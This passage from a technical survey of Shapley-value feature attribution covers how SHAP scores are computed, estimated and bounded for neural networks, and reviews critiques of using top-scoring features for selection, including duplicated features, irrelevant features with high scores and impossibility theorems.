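The 2017 paper also reports two tasks in which people divided the credit themselves. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. When the patient has both, Shapley values give each symptom 1 point, because a symptom adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, which is 1 on average. In the other task, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5, because their profit equalled the best individual score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers, from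 30 people in one task and 52 in the other, agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through a network's layers. This supports Shapley values as a fair way to share credit in small games whose rules people know, but it is weaker evidence that the scores help anyone understand a network whose rules they don't know.

### Making the scores sparse

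KernelSHAP drops the part of LIME that selects features, because the regression recovers Shapley values exactly only if it has no limit or penalty on the number of non-zero scores. A feature then gets a score of zero only if it never changes v or if its contributions cancel out. Bit b keeps its −0.1, and an image with 49 patches gets up to 49 non-zero scores. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure the effects of 100 adjectives on language models, so readers have 100 scores to interpret.

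The simplest remedy is to keep the highest scores and discard the rest. Another is to put the lasso penalty back into the regression. Lundberg and Lee did this in their experiments, including one on a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 features, and corrected for how the penalty shrinks the scores. The penalty served mainly to improve the estimates of the Shapley values, which were more accurate than those from averaging over random orders with the same number of model runs.

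If the scores must still add up to the prediction, the lasso can stop removing features, however large the penalty weight λ. In the three-bit regression, the score of b reaches zero when λ = 0.1, leaving 0.25 for a and 0.15 for c. Raising λ further changes nothing, because the remaining scores are positive and must add up to 0.4, so their total penalty is the same however the 0.4 is split between a and c. A hard limit of one feature would instead give the whole 0.4 to a.

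*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) gives other reasons to prefer a hard limit. It is hard to know in advance how many features a given λ will keep, the penalty distorts the scores that remain, and the lasso often picks the wrong features when they are correlated. Its method, sparse isotonic Shapley regression, lets the user set s, the maximum number of non-zero scores. It also replaces v with T(v), where T is an increasing function learned from the data to make the transformed values as close to additive as possible. The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first updates the scores, keeps the s largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero and rescales. The second refits T with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

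The method scores features for a whole model rather than for one prediction. In simulations with three relevant features among 10 to 25, it found all three at low and moderate noise and 62% of them in the hardest setting, though the simulated data came from the model that the method assumes. A test on Boston house prices measured each subset's worth in two ways, one an increasing function of the other. Standard Shapley values changed rank and even sign between the two, while the new scores barely changed. A learned T can undo this kind of distortion.

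A test on prostate cancer data is harder to interpret. Standard Shapley values ranked invasion of the seminal vesicles third of eight predictors of tumour volume, with more than 10% of the total importance, while She's method gave it almost none. She considers the lower score correct, partly because the variable had a p-value of 0.6 in a regression that included all the others. But that p-value measures what the variable adds when the others are already known. Shapley values also include the information it provides when other features are missing, so a high Shapley value and a high p-value can both be correct.

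No increasing transformation T can make the three-bit game additive. Learning c alone leaves v at 0.5, so an additive model must give c a score of zero whatever T is. But learning c after a raises v from 0.7 to 0.9, which requires a positive score. She's method assumes that v is non-additive because it is on the wrong scale, but here the switch feature makes it non-additive.

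## How are Shapley values computed for a network with many features?

Scoring the three-bit input took only eight values of v. Evaluating every subset of an image's 49 patches would take about 18 years at a million subsets per second.

### Why exact values are hard to compute

Some models allow a shortcut. With marginal removal, a feature of a linear model contributes the same amount to every subset, so one subset is enough to compute its score. No known shortcut works for all neural networks, and there is good evidence that none exists.

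*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for networks of sigmoid neurons, even when the features are independent. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in #P, a class of counting problems that includes counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. The result holds even for logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid neuron. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves the same for networks with one hidden layer whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1.

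The second proof relies on the efficiency axiom. Since the scores add up to the output minus the average output, anyone who has the scores and the output can work out the average. If a network outputs 1 when its d input bits satisfy a formula and 0 when they don't, its average output multiplied by 2^d is the number of solutions. A fast way to compute Shapley values would therefore be a fast way to count the solutions of any formula, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

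*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing Shapley values stays hard for several kinds of neural network even with a fixed baseline, which needs only one run of the network for each value of v. For a single decision tree, the difficulty depends on the removal method. If the data distribution is the dataset itself, marginal scores take polynomial time to compute, but computing conditional scores is NP-hard.

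These are worst-case results, so they leave open whether a particular network is easy to explain.

### Sampling orders

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate. For each order, a program adds the features one at a time and records how much v changes. With m orders and d features, the program computes v about m × d times, and each computation may need many runs of the network.

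The error is inversely proportional to the square root of m, the number of sampled orders. In the three-bit example, the contribution of c is 0, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 0.163. Sampling 100 orders therefore estimates its score of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.016. Making the estimate ten times more precise takes 10,000 orders.

Pairing each order with its reverse often reduces the error a lot. In the order a, b, c, the contributions of a, b and c are 0.2, −0.2 and 0.4. In the reverse order, they are 0.4, 0 and 0. The averages, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, are the exact Shapley values, and any other pair of opposite orders gives the same result. The result is exact because the three-bit game has no interactions among more than two features. When two features add something only together, the later one receives all the credit, and reversing the order gives that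 credit to the other. Interactions among three or more features leave some error.

### Sampling subsets

When a program samples orders, each value of v affects the scores of only two features, the one it has just added and the one it adds next. KernelSHAP makes better use of each value because it estimates all the scores in one regression. It draws random subsets with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and fits the regression only to those. The version in the popular SHAP software library also pairs each subset with its complement. When its limit on evaluations is high enough to cover all subsets of a given size, it avoids drawing the same one repeatedly.

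Using the Shapley kernel as the sampling probability is a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace it with a rule from the theory of regression. The leverage score of a data point measures how much it can influence the fitted line or plane. Sampling points in proportion to their leverage scores gives a nearly optimal fit from few points, but computing the scores normally requires going through all the points, which here means 2^d subsets. Musco and Witter proved that the leverage score of a subset S is simply

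1 / C(d, |S|),

where C(d, |S|) is again the number of subsets of that size. All sizes therefore have the same total probability. To draw a subset, a program picks a size from 1 to d − 1 at random and then picks a random subset of that size. It weights each subset in the regression to correct for the change in sampling, so the target is still the Shapley values.

With 49 patches, KernelSHAP draws 23% of its samples from subsets that keep only one patch or all but one, compared with 4% for leverage-score sampling.

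The new method, Leverage SHAP, comes with a guarantee. Write φ for the list of true scores, φ̂ for the estimates, and ‖φ‖² for the sum of the squared scores. With probability 1 − δ,

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ εγ‖φ‖²

after a number of evaluations that grows in proportion to d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ). The user chooses ε and δ, while γ depends on the game. It equals the squared error of the best additive fit, weighted by the kernel, divided by the variance of the true scores. For an additive game, γ is zero. In the three-bit example it is 0.02/0.029 = 0.69. Musco and Witter found that estimates do get worse in practice as γ rises.

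The guarantee covers the total error, so an individual small score may still have a large relative error. Guaranteeing a small relative error is NP-hard, because it would require recognising when a score is exactly zero.

They tested the method on eight datasets with models made of 100 decision trees, for which exact scores are easy to compute. With ten evaluations per feature, the average relative squared error on US census data was 0.0042, compared with 0.0104 for the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. Across the datasets, the method's error was about half that of KernelSHAP. Pairing subsets with their complements, which the library already did, had a larger effect, reducing the error by a factor of four or more. Later work by Tyler Chen and colleagues established a guarantee for KernelSHAP too.

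### Using only nearby features

Sampling doesn't use the positions of words in a text or patches in an image, although neighbours often interact more than distant features do. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses this pattern to reduce the number of subsets. It connects each word to the next, and each pixel to those beside, above and below it, and measures distance as the number of steps along these connections.

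L-Shapley, short for "local", applies Shapley's formula to a feature and its neighbours within k steps, and leaves out all other features. For a text of d words, this takes 4^k × d evaluations, so for a fixed k the number grows in proportion to the length of the text. An image of d pixels takes 2^(4k²) × d evaluations, which is about 16,000 for a 32 by 32 image even when k = 1.

C-Shapley, short for "connected", also leaves out subsets with gaps. The example that Chen and colleagues give is a review containing the words "It is not heartwarming". L-Shapley with k = 2 would test the effect of "not" in "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occurs in real text. C-Shapley tests it only in unbroken phrases such as "not heartwarming". It gives a phrase of u words the weight 2/[u(u + 1)(u + 2)], which is 1/3 for one word, 1/12 for two and 1/30 for three. The number of evaluations per word grows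 with k² instead of exponentially. (Texts with thousands of words need other shortcuts, such as the sparse transforms in the section on Banzhaf values.)

L-Shapley and C-Shapley approximate Shapley values well if distant features carry little information about each other. For L-Shapley, there must be some set of features around feature i, all within k steps of it, such that i is nearly independent of everything outside the set. This must hold whichever other features in the set are known, and whether or not the label is known. Chen and colleagues measure the remaining dependence by a stricter version of mutual information, which averages the absolute value of the logarithm. If this measure never exceeds ε, the expected error of the L-Shapley score is at most 4ε. C-Shapley also requires i to be nearly independent of features that are not connected to the phrase around it, and its bound is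 6ε. Both bounds apply when v(S) is the expected log-probability of the model's output given the features in S.

Independent features may not meet this condition. In the three-bit example, a and c are independent, but once we know the label, c tells us something about a. Suppose the bits are three words in the order a, b, c. With k = 1 and the usual v, L-Shapley gives them scores of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. The score for c is half its exact value and the score for a is two thirds of its exact value, because a and c are too far apart for L-Shapley to test them together. In the order a, c, b, the switch feature c is next to both of the bits it controls, and all three scores are exact.

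Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three text classifiers, allowing four evaluations per word. They deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews with a simple convolutional network, and both new methods beat the alternatives on news articles. On Yahoo! Answers questions, classified with a recurrent network, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and L-Shapley did poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this network relied on longer phrases. Within the budget, L-Shapley could test a word only with its two immediate neighbours, but a regression-based version of C-Shapley could test phrases of up to four words. C-Shapley also did best on two image tasks. The deletion test measures how well a method finds words that strongly affect the output, so it doesn't show how close the scores are to exact Shapley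 values.

### Training a network to output the scores

All of these methods start again for each new prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second network that reads an input and outputs all its scores in a single pass. Training it on exact Shapley values would be impractical, since someone would have to compute thousands of them first. FastSHAP avoids this by minimising the error of KernelSHAP's regression, averaged over many inputs:

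L(θ) = E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x, y; θ) )² ],

where the sum runs over the features i in S. Here θ stands for the weights of the new network, φᵢ(x, y; θ) is the score it gives feature i for class y, and v is the value function for that input and class. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a training input x and a class y at random, and draw a subset S with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel.
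2. Run the new network to get a score for every feature.
3. Add the same amount to every score so that they sum to v(all features) − v(∅).
4. Compare the sum of the scores in S with v(S) − v(∅), and adjust θ to reduce the squared difference.

If the scores always have the right sum, a network that is flexible enough and has enough data will output the exact Shapley values when it reaches the lowest possible loss. By default, the value function v comes from a surrogate model, so each training step runs the surrogate only once per subset.

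The loss does not show how accurate the scores are. For the three-bit input, even the exact scores leave an average squared error of 0.02, since no additive model fits the game exactly. A loss of 0.03 could therefore come from poor scores, or from nearly perfect scores on a game with strong interactions.

On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, Jethani and colleagues measured how many evaluations other methods needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per prediction, or 250 to 1,000 with paired subsets. Sampling feature orders together with their reverses needed 200 to 500. These methods can become more accurate with more evaluations, while FastSHAP's accuracy is fixed once training ends.

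The time savings are largest for images. Explaining 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, divided into 196 patches each, took FastSHAP about two seconds and KernelSHAP seven and a half hours. But preparing FastSHAP took eleven and a half hours, so it saves time only when explaining more than about 1,500 images. On a second collection, Imagenette, the break-even point was about 135 images.

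Computing exact scores for these images was infeasible, so Jethani and colleagues measured how much the network's classification changed when they removed the highest-scoring patches or kept only those patches. FastSHAP was better at finding patches whose removal changed the classification, and KernelSHAP with a surrogate was better at finding patches that preserved it. At least one method was probably quite inaccurate, because both were estimating Shapley values with the same kind of value function and accurate estimates should have given much closer results.

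### Proving bounds on the scores

None of these estimators shows with certainty how far a particular score is from the truth. Verified SHAP, the method of Boetius and colleagues, does. It uses techniques from neural network verification, a field that tries to prove facts about a network's output for whole ranges of inputs at once. To find the score of feature i, it proceeds as follows:

1. **Start with one branch.** A branch is a set of coalitions. The first one contains every coalition that does not include i.
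2. **Bound the marginal contribution.** Find a lower and an upper limit on v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) that hold for every coalition S in the branch.
3. **Add up the branches.** Multiply each branch's limits by the total Shapley weight of its coalitions, and sum the results. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the score.
4. **Refine.** If the bounds are too far apart, choose a branch and a feature j, and split the branch into the coalitions that include j and those that don't. Then return to step 2.

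The second step uses bound propagation. Each digit of the mask that a branch leaves open can take any value from 0 to 1, and the program computes the range of each neuron's possible values, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes 2m₁ − 3m₂ + 1 from two open digits, its value is between −2 and 3. If the neuron then replaces negative values with zero, as neurons in many networks do, the range becomes 0 to 3. The ranges tend to grow looser with each layer, so Boetius and colleagues use a tighter method that also bounds the output by linear functions of the mask.

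The third step needs the total weight of a branch, which may contain billions of coalitions. Boetius and colleagues found a short formula for it. If the branch has settled whether to include s features, and includes r of them, its weight is

Λ = 1 / [(s + 1) · C(s, r)].

For bit b in the three-bit example, the marginal contribution is −0.2 when c is unknown and 0 when c is known. The first branch has a weight of 1, so the score lies between −0.2 and 0. Splitting on a leaves both new branches with that same range. Splitting on c gives one branch where the contribution is always −0.2 and another where it is always 0. Each has a weight of 1/2, so the program gets the exact score of −0.1 without checking each coalition.

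The choice of split therefore matters a lot. The program first splits the branches that contribute most to the gap between the bounds, and it splits each one on the feature whose mask digit could have the steepest effect on the result. It also bounds v rather than the marginal contributions, so all features can share the same branches.

In the worst case the program still has to examine every coalition, but in practice it often finishes much earlier. The table gives median running times in seconds for ten predictions per dataset. "Within 10%" means every score is known to within plus or minus 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

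| Dataset | Features | Trying every subset | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Credit card default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
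| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

A margin of 10% is less useful with many features. If 60 scores add up to the network's output, they average less than 2% of it, so a 10% margin may be too wide to show whether a typical score is positive. For one sonar input, the margin had narrowed to 1.13% after 400 seconds. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the method found no tight bounds.

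The tabular networks were also small, with at most three hidden layers of 64 neurons, but size may not be the main obstacle. When Boetius and colleagues trained networks with up to 32,768 hidden neurons on the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They think the complexity of the boundary between the classes matters more. The width of the first bounds also correlated strongly with the number of branches the program eventually needed, so it can be used to estimate early on how hard a computation will be.

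Exact Shapley values can be easier to compute for images than the number of features suggests. For a handwritten 2 divided into 64 patches, with zeros as the baseline, the method computed all the exact scores in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10^19 coalitions. This was possible because the program identified large groups of coalitions across which v was constant.

### How accurate are the estimators?

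Researchers can also use exact scores for networks with more than 20 features to check the estimators on the models they are meant for. Musco and Witter had found that Leverage SHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP on tree-based models, and Boetius and colleagues found the same on neural networks. TreeMSR, a newer estimator that fits decision trees to sampled values of v, had done well on tree-based models, but its accuracy on neural networks varied widely between datasets.

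On the mushroom, credit card and car datasets, every estimator ran out of memory before reaching the accuracy of Verified SHAP. A single run of an estimator is much faster, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs. Boetius and colleagues therefore ran each estimator 100 times. For KernelSHAP, this took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, compared with 25 seconds for the exact answer. The comparison depends on the number of runs. On the car data, 100 runs took 351 seconds and the exact answer took 316, so ten runs would take about a ninth as long as the exact answer.

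### Finding only the top features

Someone who wants a short list of features does not need every feature's Shapley value. *SHAP@k* (2023) defines the task of finding the k features with the highest Shapley values, in any order. Because sampling cannot guarantee an exact answer, the task requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature on the list has a Shapley value no more than ε below the k-th highest.

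A sampling method can meet this requirement by keeping a confidence interval for each score and stopping when the intervals of the top k features lie above all the others, apart from an overlap of at most ε. The number of samples then depends mostly on the gap between the k-th score and the next one. In the three-bit example, finding the top feature takes about nine times as many samples as finding the top two, because the gap between a's 0.3 and c's 0.2 is a third as wide as the gap between c's 0.2 and b's −0.1.

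Replacing the confidence intervals with proven bounds removes the chance of error. In the example, the smallest and largest marginal contributions show that the Shapley value of a is between 0.2 and 0.4, that of c is between 0 and 0.4, and that of b is between −0.2 and 0. Bit b cannot outrank either of the others, so a and c are already known to be the top two before the first split, although their order is still unclear.

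## Do the features with the highest Shapley values make a good selection?

The simplest way to turn Shapley values into a short explanation is to keep the k features with the highest scores. This assumes that the sum of the scores in a subset S reliably indicates its value, v(S). The top k features have the largest sum, so if the assumption holds, they are also the best subset of size k. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines the same practice for choosing training examples, but its theorems cover any players and any v, so they also apply to features.

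Top-k selection works in the three-bit example. Feature a has the highest score, and its output alone is 0.7, closer to the full output of 0.9 than that of b or c alone. The top two features, a and c, together give exactly 0.9.

### Copies share the credit

Suppose a table records the same income in three columns and also contains an unrelated feature, e. With conditional removal, one copy of the income is as informative as all three. Let v(S) be 0.5, plus 0.3 if S contains at least one copy, plus 0.15 if S contains e.

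The first copy to become known adds 0.3, and the other two add nothing. Each copy comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1, while e always adds 0.15. Someone who keeps only the top feature therefore selects e and gets v = 0.65, although any copy alone would have given 0.8.

Copies can also crowd out other features. If e adds only 0.08, the three copies have the three highest Shapley values. Keeping the top two features then gives 0.8, but keeping one copy and e would give 0.88. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with training examples, where the highest scores can belong to duplicates or to examples from a single class.

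The bit d, which always equals a and which the network ignores, has a similar effect. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 1, the scores are:

| Removal | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.133 | −0.1 | 0.233 | 0.133 |

With conditional removal, d scores as high as a. Adding the copy also moves c into first place, because c is now more likely to join a subset that already contains a or d. But c alone leaves v at 0.5, the same as selecting no features. Before the copy was added, the top feature was a, which alone raises v to 0.7. The top two features are now c and either a or d, and conditional removal gives no reason to prefer a.

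Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, worked out the general effect of a copy. Write Δ(A | B) for what A adds once B is known, and Δ(A | ∅) for what it adds alone. With two features, the score of A is

½ Δ(A | ∅) + ½ Δ(A | B).

If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, the score of A becomes

⅓ Δ(A | ∅) + ⅔ Δ(A | B),

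because B or its copy now precedes A in two thirds of the orders. B and C each receive ⅓ Δ(B | ∅) + ⅙ Δ(B | A), and in general these two scores do not add up to what B received before. Two auditors could therefore rank the features of effectively the same model differently, just because one of them counts the copy as a feature.

Kumar and colleagues discuss one remedy, the asymmetric Shapley value, which averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If a causes d, d scores zero and the other three bits return to 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. But if d causes a, d gets the 0.3 and a gets zero, although the network reads a and not d. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

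Another option is to score groups of features. If the three income columns count as one player, that player scores 0.3 and ranks above e. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and also gives a positive result for group scores. Someone still has to decide which features belong together, which is harder when the features are correlated but not identical.

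Marginal removal avoids splitting the credit, but the ranking then depends on which copy the network learned to use. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning free of ties. If two features are interchangeable in the data, training can produce equally good models that rely more on one or more on the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed in this way.

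Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. For top-k selection, this brings back the original problem. If each retrained network relies on one of the three income columns at random, each column scores 0.3 in a third of the networks and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.1 and e ranks first again. Stability also matters less to someone explaining one network, since a different network can have a different explanation.

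### Different games with the same scores

Splitting credit among copies is one case of a more general problem. Because Shapley's formula keeps only one number per feature, very different games can end up with the same scores. Wang and colleagues give this example:

| Subset | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {2} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2} | 2/3 | 2/3 |
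| {1, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

Every player scores 1/3 in both games. In the first, all pairs are equally good. In the second, players 1 and 2 are copies of each other, so a good pair has to include player 3, but the scores don't show this.

They prove that for any scores and any two subsets, there is one game with those scores in which the first subset is at least as good as the second, and another in which it is worse. Without some knowledge of v, no rule that uses only the scores can be guaranteed to compare two subsets more accurately than a coin toss.

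Some knowledge of v is often available, though. Wang and colleagues also prove that the top k features are the best subset of size k if, for some group of k features, replacing a feature outside the group with one inside it never lowers v, whatever other features are known. The three-bit example meets this condition for k = 2, because replacing b with a or c always raises v. The income example fails it for k = 1, because if one copy is already known, e adds 0.15 and another copy adds nothing.

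Top-k selection is also optimal when v is an increasing function of a sum of fixed weights, one per feature. These are the games that She's learned transformation can make additive. Wang and colleagues suggest fitting such a function to v and using the error to predict whether top-k selection will work. In their experiments with training examples, the error correlated strongly with how well top-k selection worked.

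Tian and colleagues use Shapley values but don't simply select the k examples with the highest values. They score training examples separately for each validation example, then combine the scores with functions that give diminishing returns, so a second training example that helps with the same validation examples counts for less than the first. This works because accuracy is an average over many validation examples, whereas a single prediction doesn't divide into parts as naturally.

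A user can also skip the Shapley values and run a greedy search on v, which repeatedly adds the feature that improves v most. Each round needs at most d evaluations. In the income example, the search picks a copy first and e second. It can fail when features are useful only in combination, because none of them improves v alone.

### Do the axioms suit selection?

The main argument for Shapley values is that they satisfy axioms for dividing credit fairly. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use toy games to argue that these axioms can work against the goals of feature selection.

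In one of these games, three passengers who would pay $3, $7 and $10 to travel alone share a taxi, which costs as much as the longest trip. The Shapley values are $1, $3 and $6, which is a reasonable way to split the fare. But if the passengers were features and the fare were v, the third feature alone would account for the full value, and the other two would be redundant. Efficiency and symmetry would still give those two 40% of the total. A user who added features until they covered 95% of the total would keep all three.

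Symmetry also causes the problem with copies, because it requires them to have equal scores when a good selection should keep only one. Covert and colleagues found that methods that search for a best subset satisfy a weaker version of symmetry, in which either of two equivalent features can replace the other. These methods also have a counterpart to the null player axiom, since if a feature contributes nothing, there is always a best subset without it. They do not seem to have counterparts to efficiency or additivity, and the remaining axioms do not single out one method, so giving up Shapley values for selection also means giving up the claim that only one method is right.

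Critics question additivity more than any other axiom. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should be additive when features interact, and why its definition should refer to every possible subset. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature gets the same score, f(x)/d, even if one value is much larger than the rest. They object that users can't learn from such scores which change would affect the output most. For selection, however, the tie is correct, because the expected output is zero when any feature is missing, so no incomplete subset is better than another.

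The usual defence of Shapley values is that they were never meant to find the best subset. This is a reasonable defence of the scores, but it doesn't justify selecting the k features with the highest scores.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Top-k selection can fail even when the features are uncorrelated. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the prediction whatever values the other features take, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. In one of their examples, the three-bit rule without the noise, the bit b is irrelevant when c = 1 but has a nonzero Shapley value.

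In that example, b still ranks last. A later paper, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), gives a worse case. The model is a small decision tree with three independent features, and it outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. For the input (1, 1, 2), the first feature alone guarantees the output, so the other two are irrelevant.

| Known features | Expected output |
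|---|---|
| None | 1.417 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.667 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 and any others | 1 |

The Shapley values are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3. Learning feature 1 lowers the expected output to 1 if feature 3 is unknown, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if feature 3 is known. The weighted effects cancel, so feature 1 gets a score of zero even though it is the only relevant feature. Ranking by score puts feature 2 first, and ranking by absolute value puts feature 3 first. Selecting features 2 and 3, the top two by absolute value, leaves the expected output at 0.5, while selecting feature 1 alone gives the correct 1.

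Someone who used these scores to choose a short list of features would get the wrong list, although the scores can be defended as correct measures of something else. Feature 3 has a large negative score because someone who did not yet know feature 1 would expect a much lower output after learning feature 3. In the three-bit example, b scores −0.1 for the same reason.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any number of binary features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value, but the proof doesn't show how common such cases are. Huang and Marques-Silva report that they are not at all uncommon, but their algorithms need a complete table of the function's outputs, which doubles in size with each added binary feature,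 so they can't be used on networks with many inputs.

The critics have changed their view of what is wrong with Shapley values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed and suggested that the formula counts some subsets that it shouldn't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function v and keeps Shapley's formula. It proposes replacing v with a function based on whether the features in S are sufficient to determine the prediction. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't.

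For the decision tree, this gives feature 1 a score of 1 and the others 0. In the three-bit example, only subsets containing both a and c are sufficient to preserve the prediction that the label is more likely to be 1 than 0, so a and c each score 0.5 and b scores 0.

The new scores make top-k selection more reliable but don't guarantee a good subset. If one feature is sufficient alone, no other feature can outscore it. But when the sufficient sets are larger, the top-scoring features may not form one. Suppose features p and q together fix the prediction, and so does r together with any two of four other features. Then r scores 0.305, p and q score 0.205 each, and the other four score 0.071 each. The top two are r and either p or q, which do not fix the prediction, although p and q would. The new value function also requires testing whether a subset is sufficient, which can be very slow for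 a neural network.

Other papers propose alternatives to Shapley values. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) builds scores from the minimal sufficient sets alone, which rules out Shapley values because they also depend on other subsets. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining the answers to database queries, accepts that the critique casts doubt on SHAP's theoretical guarantees and suggests a family of related measures.

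As of April 2026, Létoffé and colleagues still described SHAP's value function as critically flawed and their own scores as corrected. The dispute is partly about what "important" should mean. If it means "needed to guarantee the prediction", the critics are right that SHAP's scores can mislead. But an irrelevant feature can also be important in the sense of being informative to someone who knows only part of the input.

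### An impossibility theorem

People also use Shapley values to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A refused applicant might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. Kumar and colleagues show why this inference can be wrong, using a network with one input that computes f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a score of 2. But 2 is the maximum output, so any change in x would lower it.

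In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalized this kind of example into a theorem that covers every scoring method that is both complete and linear. Completeness here is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity means that if the network is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages a network's gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

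Now choose any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling. A user sees the scores and tries to tell which one is true. The theorem states that, for any rule the user might follow,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where specificity is the rule's worst rate of correct answers over all networks that behave in the first way, and sensitivity is its worst rate over those that behave in the second. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1.

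The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature is continuous, and the background data used to compute the scores include values of it outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large networks of the common kind that replaces negative values with zero can do this when the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

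With one feature, the score is f(x) minus the average output. In the proof, these assumptions let us change the network far from x, which alters the average without affecting how the network behaves near x. We can therefore give a network that rises at x and one that falls at x any scores we choose, including the same score.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained on real data might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better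 on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

None of this directly shows that top-k selection chooses badly, because predicting the effect of a change is a different task from choosing informative features. Wang and colleagues based their approach on this work, and their theorem about pairs of subsets is the closest equivalent result for selection.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the network directly. For example, a user may want to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs of the network are enough to detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) instead cites the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues and the critique by Kumar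 and colleagues as reasons to prefer sufficient sets to scores.

### Tests of SAGE and Shapley effects

Two variants of the Shapley value score features for a whole dataset. Shapley effects measure each feature's contribution to variation in the model's output, while SAGE values measure each feature's contribution to the model's accuracy.

If SAGE measures accuracy by cross-entropy, then v(S) for the perfect three-bit network is the mutual information between the bits in S and the label. Features a and b each have a Shapley value of 0.197 bits, and c has a value of 0.137 bits. Selecting the top two therefore leaves out c, the switch feature, which is needed whenever a and b differ.

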